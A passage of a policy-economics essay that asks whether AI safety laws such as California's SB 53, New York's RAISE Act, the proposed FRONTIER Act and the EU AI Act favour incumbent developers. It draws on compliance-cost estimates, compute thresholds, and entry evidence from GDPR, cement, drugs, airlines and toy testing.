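OpenAI is harder to classify at first, because it asked for lighter treatment in Brussels in 2022 and for licensing in Washington in 2023. The private request in Brussels deserves more weight than the public one in Washington. From 2024 to the spring of 2026, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, sought relief from state laws and backed a liability shield. Those actions show about as clear a preference for weak rules as any in the record. Its June blueprint was stricter, but it is recent and could reflect either a change of mind or a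 response to public alarm.

In 2024 Anthropic weakened a bill and then cautiously supported it. In 2025 it backed modest disclosure laws that most of its competitors resisted, and suffered some political harm for it. That fits sincerity better than either alternative explanation. The leaked 2026 draft fits the weak-rule hypothesis, or at least a wish for protection from the government. The November proposals again fit sincerity, though a leading company that wanted to slow its competitors might have proposed something similar.

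The barrier hypothesis has the weakest support. The best evidence for it is Altman's licensing plan, which he later dropped. None of these companies asked lawmakers to put the same duties on small firms as on large ones, and several of the rules they opposed would have applied only to large firms. A narrower suspicion remains about barriers to well-funded challengers near the frontier and to developers of open-weight models.

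Much of the evidence about developers' motives is private. Federal lobbying disclosures list the bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took. Comments to federal agencies are easier to study. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, and the researchers found little sign that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. There is no similar archive of meetings and confidential drafts, and the public has seen Anthropic's draft only because somebody leaked it.

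Even a complete archive might not settle the question for Anthropic, which sells its models partly on a reputation for safety. Its leaders could believe in a strict law that also improves the company's market position, and they may not know themselves which reason matters more to them. Legislators can still check whether the company's next draft gives states the freedom that Amodei promised them in his essay.

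## What compliance costs, and whom it keeps out

Whether a safety rule keeps competitors out depends on what it costs, which firms have to pay, and how large those firms are, regardless of what developers wanted from these laws.

### When an incumbent gains from a costly rule

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman asked when a dominant firm would profit from a measure that also raised its own costs. If P is the market price, A the firm's average cost and Q its output, its profit is (P − A)Q. Suppose a rule raises the price by ΔP and the firm's average cost by ΔA. At the same output, its profit changes by

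(ΔP − ΔA)Q

A firm gains from a new rule if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a large vendor sells its loan tool to 1,000 banks for €100,000 a year each, and a new rule costs it €1 million a year, or €1,000 per bank. If the rule raises the market price by €3,000, the vendor is €2 million a year better off. If the price rises by only €500, the vendor is €500,000 a year worse off.

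Raising rivals' costs has an advantage over predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. It can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in the market, as long as they charge more or sell less.

That reasoning works best for costs that grow with sales. A fixed cost, such as writing a safety framework, does not change the price that maximizes a vendor's profit, so it raises the market price mainly by driving some vendors out or discouraging new ones. The incumbent then gains only if the missing vendors would have kept the price down. If ten tiny vendors quit but another large vendor still competes for every bank, the price may hardly move, and the incumbent has spent €1 million for nothing. This seriously weakens the claim that the leading AI developers profit from rules that small firms can't afford, because the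 leading developers' strongest competitors are each other.

### The smallest firm that can survive

Let m be the share of each euro of revenue that a firm keeps after paying the costs that grow with sales. Let K be its ordinary fixed costs per year and F its fixed compliance cost per year. The firm breaks even when its revenue is

R = (K + F)/m

For example, a small vendor might keep 70 cents of each euro of revenue and spend €1.2 million a year on engineers and rent. It needs €1.71 million in revenue to break even, or €1.91 million if compliance adds €137,400 a year. With €1.8 million in revenue, it would make a profit without the rule but lose money with it.

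A cost proportional to revenue has a much smaller effect on the break-even point. If compliance cost 1 percent of revenue instead, the vendor would need €1.74 million in revenue to break even. A firm with €2 million in revenue would pay €20,000, and one with €200 million would pay €2 million.

AI rules impose both fixed and proportional costs. The cost of human review of rejected loans rises roughly in proportion to the number of applications, because more applications require more reviewers. Written policies and registrations are mostly fixed costs. Testing costs depend on how many models a firm has and hardly at all on how many customers use them.

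### The dispute over the EU figures

The EU's AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk product, such as the loan tool, to have a quality management system. This is a set of written procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring the product. The think tank CEPS worked on the cost study for the European Commission's original proposal. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) put the cost of an entirely new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Here is what that would mean for two vendors that both start from nothing and pay for maintenance from the first year:

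| Period | Cost per year | Share of €2 million revenue | Share of €200 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | €264,400–€401,400 | 13–20% | 0.13–0.20% |
| Each later year | €71,400 | 3.6% | 0.04% |
| Average over five years | €110,000–€137,400 | 5.5–6.9% | 0.06–0.07% |

A small vendor with the costs in the earlier example and €2 million in revenue would make a profit of €200,000 a year without the rule. Compliance would take more than half of that on average, and the first year's bill would exceed the whole profit, so the vendor would have to borrow or find an investor. The large vendor's profit would barely change. The hundredfold difference is probably somewhat exaggerated, because a large vendor has more products and staff for the system to cover, but the small vendor would still bear a far heavier burden.

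Mueller claimed in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a typical small or mid-sized business deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000, about 40 percent of profits for a firm with €10 million in turnover. He was writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that criticized the proposed act.

CEPS replied that he had probably added its €330,000 and €71,400 figures together. Only a firm with no quality management system would pay the full setup cost, and its second product would cost less than its first. CEPS also pointed out that the requirement applies only to providers of high-risk systems, the firms that develop them or sell them under their own name. In the loan case, the vendor rather than the bank would need a quality management system.

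Mueller's percentage also compares mostly one-time costs with a single year's profit. Spread over five years, even the higher estimate comes to about 14 percent of that firm's profit, which is still a lot of money. The €400,000 figure was wrongly presented as typical, but it is close to what a new vendor with no procedures might pay in its first year, and new vendors are the firms that matter most for a barrier to entry.

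The €31 billion estimate is much weaker. According to CEPS, Mueller seems to have taken the CEPS estimate that compliance adds 17 percent to the cost of an AI system and applied it to all AI investment in Europe. CEPS had assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, which alone would reduce the total to about €3 billion. The 17 percent figure is also for a firm that doesn't already meet any of the requirements, although most firms make some effort to check that their products are accurate.

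Firms that already have a quality management system pay less because they can extend it. A company that makes medical software, for example, will usually have documented how it handles design changes and complaints. The final Act goes further for banks, which can meet most of the quality management requirement by following existing governance rules in financial law. A large bank that builds its own loan tool therefore has a cost advantage over a startup that wants to sell it one. This favors incumbents in banking and medicine, but a giant AI developer may have no quality management system to extend.

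In a later model by the firm Intellera Consulting, the estimated cost of compliance depends heavily on the method. Pellegrino's *The AI Act* describes a hypothetical company with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. The estimate was about €4 million when the researchers calculated compliance as a share of the market value of the company's AI, but €301,200, or 1.3 percent of revenue, when they added up the cost of development and compliance work. Help from EU-supported innovation hubs and testing facilities reduced the lower estimate to €229,444.

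All of these figures are forecasts, and the EU has delayed the first real test of them. In 2026 it postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, gives small vendors more time to raise the money to comply.

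The Act already offered small firms some relief, including simpler technical documentation, lower fees for outside assessments and lower maximum fines. Firms with fewer than ten employees could also use a simplified quality management system. The Omnibus proposal opened that option to all small and medium-sized firms and extended several of the other concessions to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and usually no more than €150 million in turnover. If the simplified system cost half as much, the vendor with €2 million in revenue would spend about 3 percent of its revenue on it each year instead of 6. The mid-cap concessions don't help a five-person startup, and they lower costs for competitors that can have a hundred times as many employees.

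### Whom the frontier laws cover

American frontier laws concern catastrophic risks and apply to far fewer companies. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act all define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The heavier duties also depend on the developer's size.

| Law | Status | Who has the heavier duties | What they must do |
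|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarize risk assessments |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same, plus filings with a new state office |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Report on risks, pay for an independent audit every year |
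| FRONTIER Act (federal) | In committee | *Large:* over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Framework, annual audit, registration and fees |
| | | *Very large:* over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | All of this, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that lawmakers should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A frontier developer below the revenue line has few obligations. Before releasing a frontier model, it must publish a short report with facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. One employee could probably write this report in a few weeks. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15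 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, although a framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk. According to another finding in the law, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. This fits the suspicion that lawmakers copy what incumbents already do, but the full framework is required only of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

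New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. The amendments aligned some of its main definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the same two tiers of developer. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer that complies in California can reuse most of the work. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts.

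Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent third parties to audit developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed it on July 6 (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets all three state laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

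The size tests in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover some challengers that California treats as small. A startup with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over the past three years would have the lighter duties under SB 53 but would be a large developer under the House bill. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take a quarter of the startup's annual revenue but only about 1 percent of its annual AI spending. The second figure is the better guide to whether the startup could pay, because a company like this relies on investors' money. Oddly, a company that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not count as a large developer.

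The bill would also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. This resembles a license, but the registration provisions give officials no grounds for rejecting a complete and truthful statement. The government would license the verifiers instead. A shortage of verifiers could cause delays, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years.

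Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies" and not on startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That describes the audits fairly, but a frontier developer of any size would have to publish transparency reports and disclose critical incidents within 72 hours, and would risk a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A startup that published a report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, though a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for an honest delay.

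### Compliance compared with training

Training a model with 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million in chip rental, before salaries and failed experiments. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, the training run would take about 70 million chip-hours, and this estimate assumes each hour costs $2. Newer chips would make it cheaper. National Law Review described the RAISE Act, before its final amendments, as covering models with compute costs above $100 million, a similar amount.

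No comparable estimate exists for the frontier laws' paperwork, but ten specialists at $400,000 each and a $1 million audit would cost $5 million a year. That is less than 4 percent of the cost of the $140 million training run, and a developer that trains several models a year would spread the expense across them. Even $20 million would be a seventh of the run's cost. These laws also require no permission before release, so they avoid the delays that licensing could cause.

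Compliance adds proportionally more to the cost of a training run at a lower compute threshold. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so spending $5 million on compliance would add more than a third to the price. The argument that compliance costs are a barrier to entry is much more plausible at that threshold, unless the law also has a revenue test.

### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

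Information Anthropic released in December 2026 suggests that the 10^26 threshold is already out of date. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less computation than the threshold. The pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that many used "considerably less" and that the computation counted includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at a task.

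That detail matters because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the computation used for reinforcement learning, as well as for the original training run, fine-tuning and other significant changes to the model. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are therefore not frontier models under either text. The count may also leave out the computation that went into a larger model whose answers a developer uses to train a smaller one, since neither definition mentions it. A company might therefore produce a very capable small model and stay below the threshold.

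Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. A commenter replying to backslashN guesses that its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed 10^26. But the framework and transparency duties in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply only to a developer's frontier models. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when the developer releases a frontier model, and it encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Under either text, Anthropic could release ten capable models below the threshold without publishing a report on any of them.

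A newcomer could therefore match many of 2026's Claude models and have no obligations under SB 53. This is strong evidence that the law doesn't keep out challengers, and it gives some support to critics who think the rules are too weak.

The gap will probably widen. The same commenter guesses that building Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods achieve about three times as much with the same computation. If so, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, and it can recommend a lower threshold.

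Anthropic wants the threshold set at 10^25 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the reasoning of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He said that a threshold of 10^26 alone misses capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. He also thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently.

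However, a lower threshold alone might not have brought that incident under SB 53, because the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition.

David Sacks objected to the 10^25 proposal four days before Anthropic published its data. He said it could burden smaller developers and was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's figures weaken that comparison, since some frontier models took less than 10^26. His point about cost is stronger. A startup with $30 million in revenue could afford a $14 million training run, and a $5 million compliance bill would take a sixth of its revenue. A $500 million revenue threshold, like the one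 in Anthropic's leaked draft, would spare the startup most of that bill.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, regardless of the developer's revenue. A small European developer could therefore have to do more under the AI Act than under any of the American laws.

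Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss could cover an efficiently trained model that falls below a compute threshold. But it would not account for what the model learned afterwards, which the state laws are at least meant to count.

### Vendors and open-weight developers

Building on a frontier model does not by itself give the loan tool's vendor any duties under SB 53. Even if the vendor fine-tunes the model, it counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act's definition is less explicit on this point, and clarifying it would help vendors that modify very large open models.

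A vendor could still pay indirectly if the developer raised its prices. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in revenue passes a $5 million compliance cost on to all its customers in proportion to their spending. A vendor that pays $200,000 a year for access to the model would pay another $200 a year. The EU's quality management system would cost the same vendor more than €100,000 a year on average.

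Small vendors of high-risk products in Europe therefore face a much higher barrier than any frontier AI developer in the United States. Large AI developers do not necessarily gain from this barrier, because they lose customers if small vendors give up, unless they sell competing products themselves. The more obvious winners are established vendors of banking software and the banks that can build their own tools.

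Under SB 53, open-weight developers have the same reporting duties as other developers. The law's requirements for frameworks and reports do not oblige a developer to recall a model or monitor every user, so the law does not make open release impossible. A developer that publishes its weights may have fewer incidents to report, because it sees less of what its users do.

The FRONTIER Act would be harder on developers that publish their models' weights. It treats publishing weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report. A very large developer such as Meta, but not a startup, would also need a verifier to assess whether its safeguards ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This would be harder to show if users could remove the safeguards.

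The bill's emergency powers apply regardless of a developer's revenue. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating the order could cost up to $10 million per day. An open-weight developer could stop distributing the files but could not recall copies already downloaded. A reasonable order would require only what the developer could do, but the bill's summary includes no such limit, so an investor in an open-weight startup would have to take the risk into account.

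## What happened to entry in other regulated industries

Some other industries, unlike AI, have been regulated long enough for economists to count the firms that entered after the rules took effect.

The closest precedent for small AI vendors is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on May 25, 2018. Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and people can ask the firm to show them the data it holds about them or to delete it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of global annual revenue, whichever is greater.

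The GDPR is hard to study because researchers struggle to find firms that it did not affect. It applies even to a Canadian shop that ships to Germany, and many firms changed their practices worldwide. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, adds that regulators enforced it unevenly and many firms complied only in part. Data from after May 2018 therefore reflect the law as it was enforced and followed, which is not quite the law as written.

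### Apps after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing from the store each quarter, but about 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent from its level before the law.

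The apps that left had only about 3 percent of total usage, so users hardly noticed. The apps that developers never launched may matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as entry as a whole. This suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, since higher costs would otherwise have put off only the failures. From these declines, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, leaving aside any gain in privacy.

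The study's main weakness is that it has no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the GDPR, 42 percent of apps by EU developers closed, but so did 38 to 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. The law may have affected developers everywhere, or something else may have caused the closures.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that the number of apps in Google's store fell because Google was removing outdated and low-quality ones. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before GDPR enforcement began, and about half a million more by the end of April. Apple's store had no comparable drop.

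The Oxford objection is convincing for exits, since developers are unlikely to have abandoned more than a hundred thousand apps on the same day. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave. However, Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so this pattern fits both explanations.

The fall in entry is harder to dismiss, because new apps fell by about half on Apple's store as well. But entry had begun to fall on both stores before the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, though a maturing market could produce the same decline. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR almost certainly prevented some apps from launching,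 but it is much less certain that it caused the whole decline.

### Websites and their vendors

A second study concerns businesses that buy from other businesses, so it is closer to the case of the bank and its loan tool. Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, host videos and count visitors. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) records which vendors more than 27,000 websites used during 2018 when the visitor appeared to be in France.

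One week after enforcement began, the websites had cut their ties to vendors by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. The increase did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that it came from the websites' preference for large vendors rather than from visitors' greater trust in them.

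By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, but in advertising, sites still used 6 percent fewer vendors and concentration was 6 percent higher. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, and vendor use had been growing for years, so the recovery could hide some lasting damage. The recovery could also reflect weak enforcement, because regulators did not fine anyone in this market until the end of 2020. The study measured market shares, not prices, so it cannot show that customers paid more.

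The result suggests that small vendors may lose customers in a way that compliance budgets don't account for. A bank that fears a fine might replace a five-person vendor with a well-known one, even if the small vendor has paid for compliance and complies fully.

Google and Facebook adapted to the GDPR better than their smaller competitors did, at least for a few months, but they had not asked for this advantage. Large American technology companies lobbied to soften the law while lawmakers were drafting it, and French regulators later fined Google and Facebook over their use of cookies.

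### Investment in new ventures

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world from 2014 to 2019. After enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, EU technology ventures made 26 percent fewer deals per month relative to American ones. First-round deals, the closest measure of entry, fell by 18 percent. The fall was 23 percent for ventures selling to consumers and 12 percent for those selling to businesses.

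Investors from far away pulled back most:

| Investor's location | Fall in number of EU deals | Fall in amount per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22% | 42% |
| Another EU country | 16% | 36% |
| Same country as the venture | 12% | 28% |

Jia and colleagues think local investors understood the law and its enforcement better. If so, part of the harm came from uncertainty rather than the cost of complying. An AI startup would probably be among the more exposed ventures, since *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021) reports a fall of about 31 percent for ventures that rely heavily on data.

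The comparison with the United States has a serious weakness, because money can move between the two places. Suppose each side would have had 100 deals, and the GDPR moves ten from the EU to the United States. The EU then has 90 deals and the United States 110, so the EU appears to be 18 percent behind although it lost only 10 percent. Some investment probably did move this way. Jia, Jin and colleagues, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors did fewer EU deals and turned to ventures closer to home. This shift still hurts European founders, but the 26 percent figure probably overstates the damage.

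A comparison within one country avoids that problem. Johnson's survey describes a British study by Koutroumpis and colleagues, who found 12 percent less entry and 13 percent more exit in sectors that the privacy regulator scrutinized more closely. The regulator may have chosen sectors that already had other troubles, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of regulation either. But it counts firms instead of apps, and it is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the halving of new apps.

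These figures don't show that the GDPR was a mistake. Johnson also reports that by the law's second year, EU firms using Microsoft's cloud service stored 26 percent less data relative to American firms, and reducing data storage was one of the law's aims. Polish students surveyed before enforcement valued the rights the GDPR grants at about €6.50 per person per month. Their answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what Europeans in general would pay, but leaving privacy out of the assessment amounts to valuing it at zero.

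### New cement plants

The best evidence that a rule can enrich established firms comes from cement. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require operating permits for large polluters and an additional environmental certification for brand-new plants. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) studied American cement makers from 1980 to 1999 and found that firms opened 15 plants before the amendments and four afterwards.

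Ryan inferred the cost of entry from firms' behavior. If a new plant would be profitable and nobody builds one, the cost of building it must be high. Ryan estimated that the average cost of entry rose 22 percent, from about $183 million to $223 million. The costs of expanding or closing an existing plant did not change significantly.

Ryan then simulated a typical regional market with the old and new entry costs. If the market starts with two plants, the larger one gains about $33 million in present value because fewer competitors enter. That is well above the industry's estimate of $5 million to $10 million for an existing plant's permits. If the market starts with no plants, producers' profits fall by about a quarter because each must pay the higher entry cost. Consumers lose more than $60 million in either case.

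The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Industry sources expected the new certification to add only $5 million to $10 million to the cost of a plant, while Ryan's estimate is about $40 million. Certification may bring delays and risks beyond its direct expense. Or something else may have discouraged new plants after 1990, in which case a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute its effect to the amendments. Weak demand is not an obvious explanation, since American cement consumption rose by 44 percent between 1991 and 1998, although imports tripled over the same years and met part of that demand.

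Ryan puts the nationwide loss to consumers and producers at $810 million or more. The figure leaves out both the value of the cleaner air that the law was meant to bring and the pollution avoided because the industry produced less cement. Ryan acknowledges that these benefits could outweigh the loss. The timing was unfortunate, though, because new plants faced the certification at once, while the Environmental Protection Agency took 12 years to issue final requirements for the newly regulated pollutants.

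Cement makers do not seem to have planned this. Their trade association went to court to fight parts of the amendments that would have cost them money. Ryan offers no evidence that it asked for the certification of new plants, though existing cement makers profited from that requirement.

### Drugs and medical devices

In 1962, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs worked, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) estimated how the Food and Drug Administration's rules affected firms with large and small research budgets. It used British research productivity as a comparison to separate the effect of American regulation from worldwide trends.

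Small American firms suffered what Thomas calls "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms apparently benefited, because weaker competition raised their sales. Drug makers had resisted much of the 1962 law, so the largest firms again seem to have adapted to regulation rather than planned it to their advantage.

Britain is an imperfect comparison because it also regulated drugs and its industry differed in other ways. The cause of the American decline in new drugs was disputed, and *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, had earlier listed five competing hypotheses. Research productivity is also different from entry, although a small firm that can no longer develop drugs will not challenge a large one for long. The public gained from having fewer useless or dangerous drugs, which Thomas did not set out to measure.

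Ariel Dora Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first high-risk medical device of each type spent about seven months, or 34 percent, longer in the approval process than the devices that followed it. Carpenter's model of drug approval, in which the first firm to enter a market gets a quicker decision, therefore does not carry over to medical devices. Small firms were less likely to be first, perhaps because they could not afford to wait.

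Technical novelty explained little of the pioneer's delay. Approval became faster once the Food and Drug Administration had published objective guidelines for a type of device, so the pioneer seems to have waited while the regulator learned what to require, and its competitors benefited. The comparison covers only devices that won approval, so it cannot show how many firms gave up. It suggests that an AI licensing agency could delay the leading developer more than the companies behind it, at least until the agency knew what to require. A leader that expected this would have less reason to want licensing as protection from competitors.

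### Airlines that could not get permission

The US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry directly. From 1938, an airline that wanted to fly between states needed a certificate stating that the public convenience and necessity required its service. The 16 major airlines already flying received their certificates automatically. Between 1950 and 1974, the Board received 79 applications to enter the scheduled domestic market and granted none. It did license smaller regional airlines, but mostly kept them off the major routes.

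The Civil Aeronautics Board did not regulate flights within a single state. On those flights, Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest in Texas charged roughly half of what regulated airlines charged for similar distances. Good weather and busy routes may explain part of this difference, but probably not most of it. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, many new airlines started, but a large number soon failed.

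The established airlines had wanted this system. Their trade association supported the 1938 law, and most of them, with United the main exception, opposed deregulation in the 1970s. Carpenter and Moss's doubts about this case are reasonable, because the Board also had public aims, such as preventing the bankruptcies that had troubled the early industry. But the airlines supported entry control, received it and then defended it, which is much closer to Stigler's theory than the case of the cement makers.

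The Board regulated routes and fares, though people often cite its record as an argument against safety regulation. A separate body, now the Federal Aviation Administration, was responsible for safety from 1958, and its rules stayed in force after 1978 while new airlines entered. Amodei named this agency as a model for AI, and its record with airlines suggests that strict safety rules need not prevent entry. The market for large passenger jets is a less reassuring precedent because two companies dominate it. However, the cost of developing a jet would keep most newcomers out even without certification, much as the cost of chips does at the AI frontier.

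### Toy testing and Mattel's laboratories

In 2007 Mattel, one of the world's largest toy makers, recalled millions of toys, some for lead paint and others for small magnets that children could swallow. The largest American toy makers then took the unusual step of asking the federal government to require safety testing for all toys. The next year Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which required manufacturers to have independent laboratories test children's products.

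As an exception, the law let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission was satisfied that managers could not influence the results. In 2009 the Commission gave this permission to several laboratories owned by Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law. A carpenter who had never used lead paint still had to pay an outside laboratory.

A $1,000 test adds $5 to the cost of each toy in a batch of 200, but only a twentieth of a cent per toy in a batch of two million. Small toy makers organized against the law requiring such tests, and in 2011 Congress eased the testing rules for manufacturers with revenue of $1 million or less on products made in batches of up to 7,500. These manufacturers still needed outside tests for some hazards, including lead paint.

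Established companies did seek this rule, but they had a good reason besides harming small competitors, since parents had stopped trusting their toys. Mattel's permission to test in its own laboratories looks more suspicious, because any manufacturer could apply for it but only a large one is likely to own a laboratory. To call this capture, a critic would need to show that Mattel's influence produced the exception and that its laboratories were less reliable than independent ones. The evidence that small firms were harmed is also thin, since it is largely their own testimony rather than a count of closures. Children gained whatever protection the tests provided, regardless of who asked for the law.

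### The economy as a whole

The rate at which Americans start businesses has fallen for decades, so economists have looked at whether it fell more in heavily regulated industries. It should have if safety and environmental rules usually kept new firms out.

Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018), found little evidence that federal regulation caused the decline. They measured regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in the rules that apply to each industry, then compared the counts with rates of business creation and hiring. Those rates had not fallen more in industries with more regulation. But James Bailey and Diana Thomas, using the same kind of word count for 1998 to 2011 in *Regulating Away Competition* (2017), found fewer new firms and slower job growth in more heavily regulated industries,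 with small firms hurt more than large ones.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Regulation could prevent some firms in each industry and still have too little effect to explain a national decline that also affected lightly regulated industries. Both studies also use a crude measure that counts a "must" in a disclosure form as much as a "must" in a licensing rule. A federal word count would also miss California's SB 53, which is a state law. I would not use either study to predict the effect of a particular AI law, but together they make it hard to argue that regulation always leads to fewer startups.

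*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, measures costs more directly, using data on jobs and tasks from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of payroll that employers spent on compliance. The share averaged about 1.3 percent. It was highest at workplaces with about 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones.

A simple fixed cost would not produce this pattern. Exemptions and light enforcement probably spare many small firms, while the largest firms spread the cost over more workers. The estimate may also understate small firms' costs, since they often hire outside lawyers and accountants instead of employing compliance staff, and it omits firms that never opened. Still, it suggests that companies just large enough to lose their exemptions may face the most pressure. In AI, these could be the well-funded challengers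 that the FRONTIER Act would cover and SB 53 would mostly spare.

### Which cases resemble AI

Frontier AI development looks most like the cement industry, where a few firms compete and a newcomer must spend a great deal before it sells anything, but the rules are quite different. The 1990 amendments raised the estimated cost of entry into cement by 22 percent and required an extra certification only for new plants. For an AI developer that needs $1 billion to reach the frontier, a 22 percent increase would be $220 million, far more than any plausible cost of publishing a safety framework. SB 53's heavier duties also fall mainly on incumbents. The cement case would become relevant if a law required costly approval for new models and exempted those already on sale.

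Cement is too heavy to ship far, so a plant's owner can profit if one nearby competitor drops out. AI developers sell worldwide against several strong competitors, so they have less to gain if one drops out.

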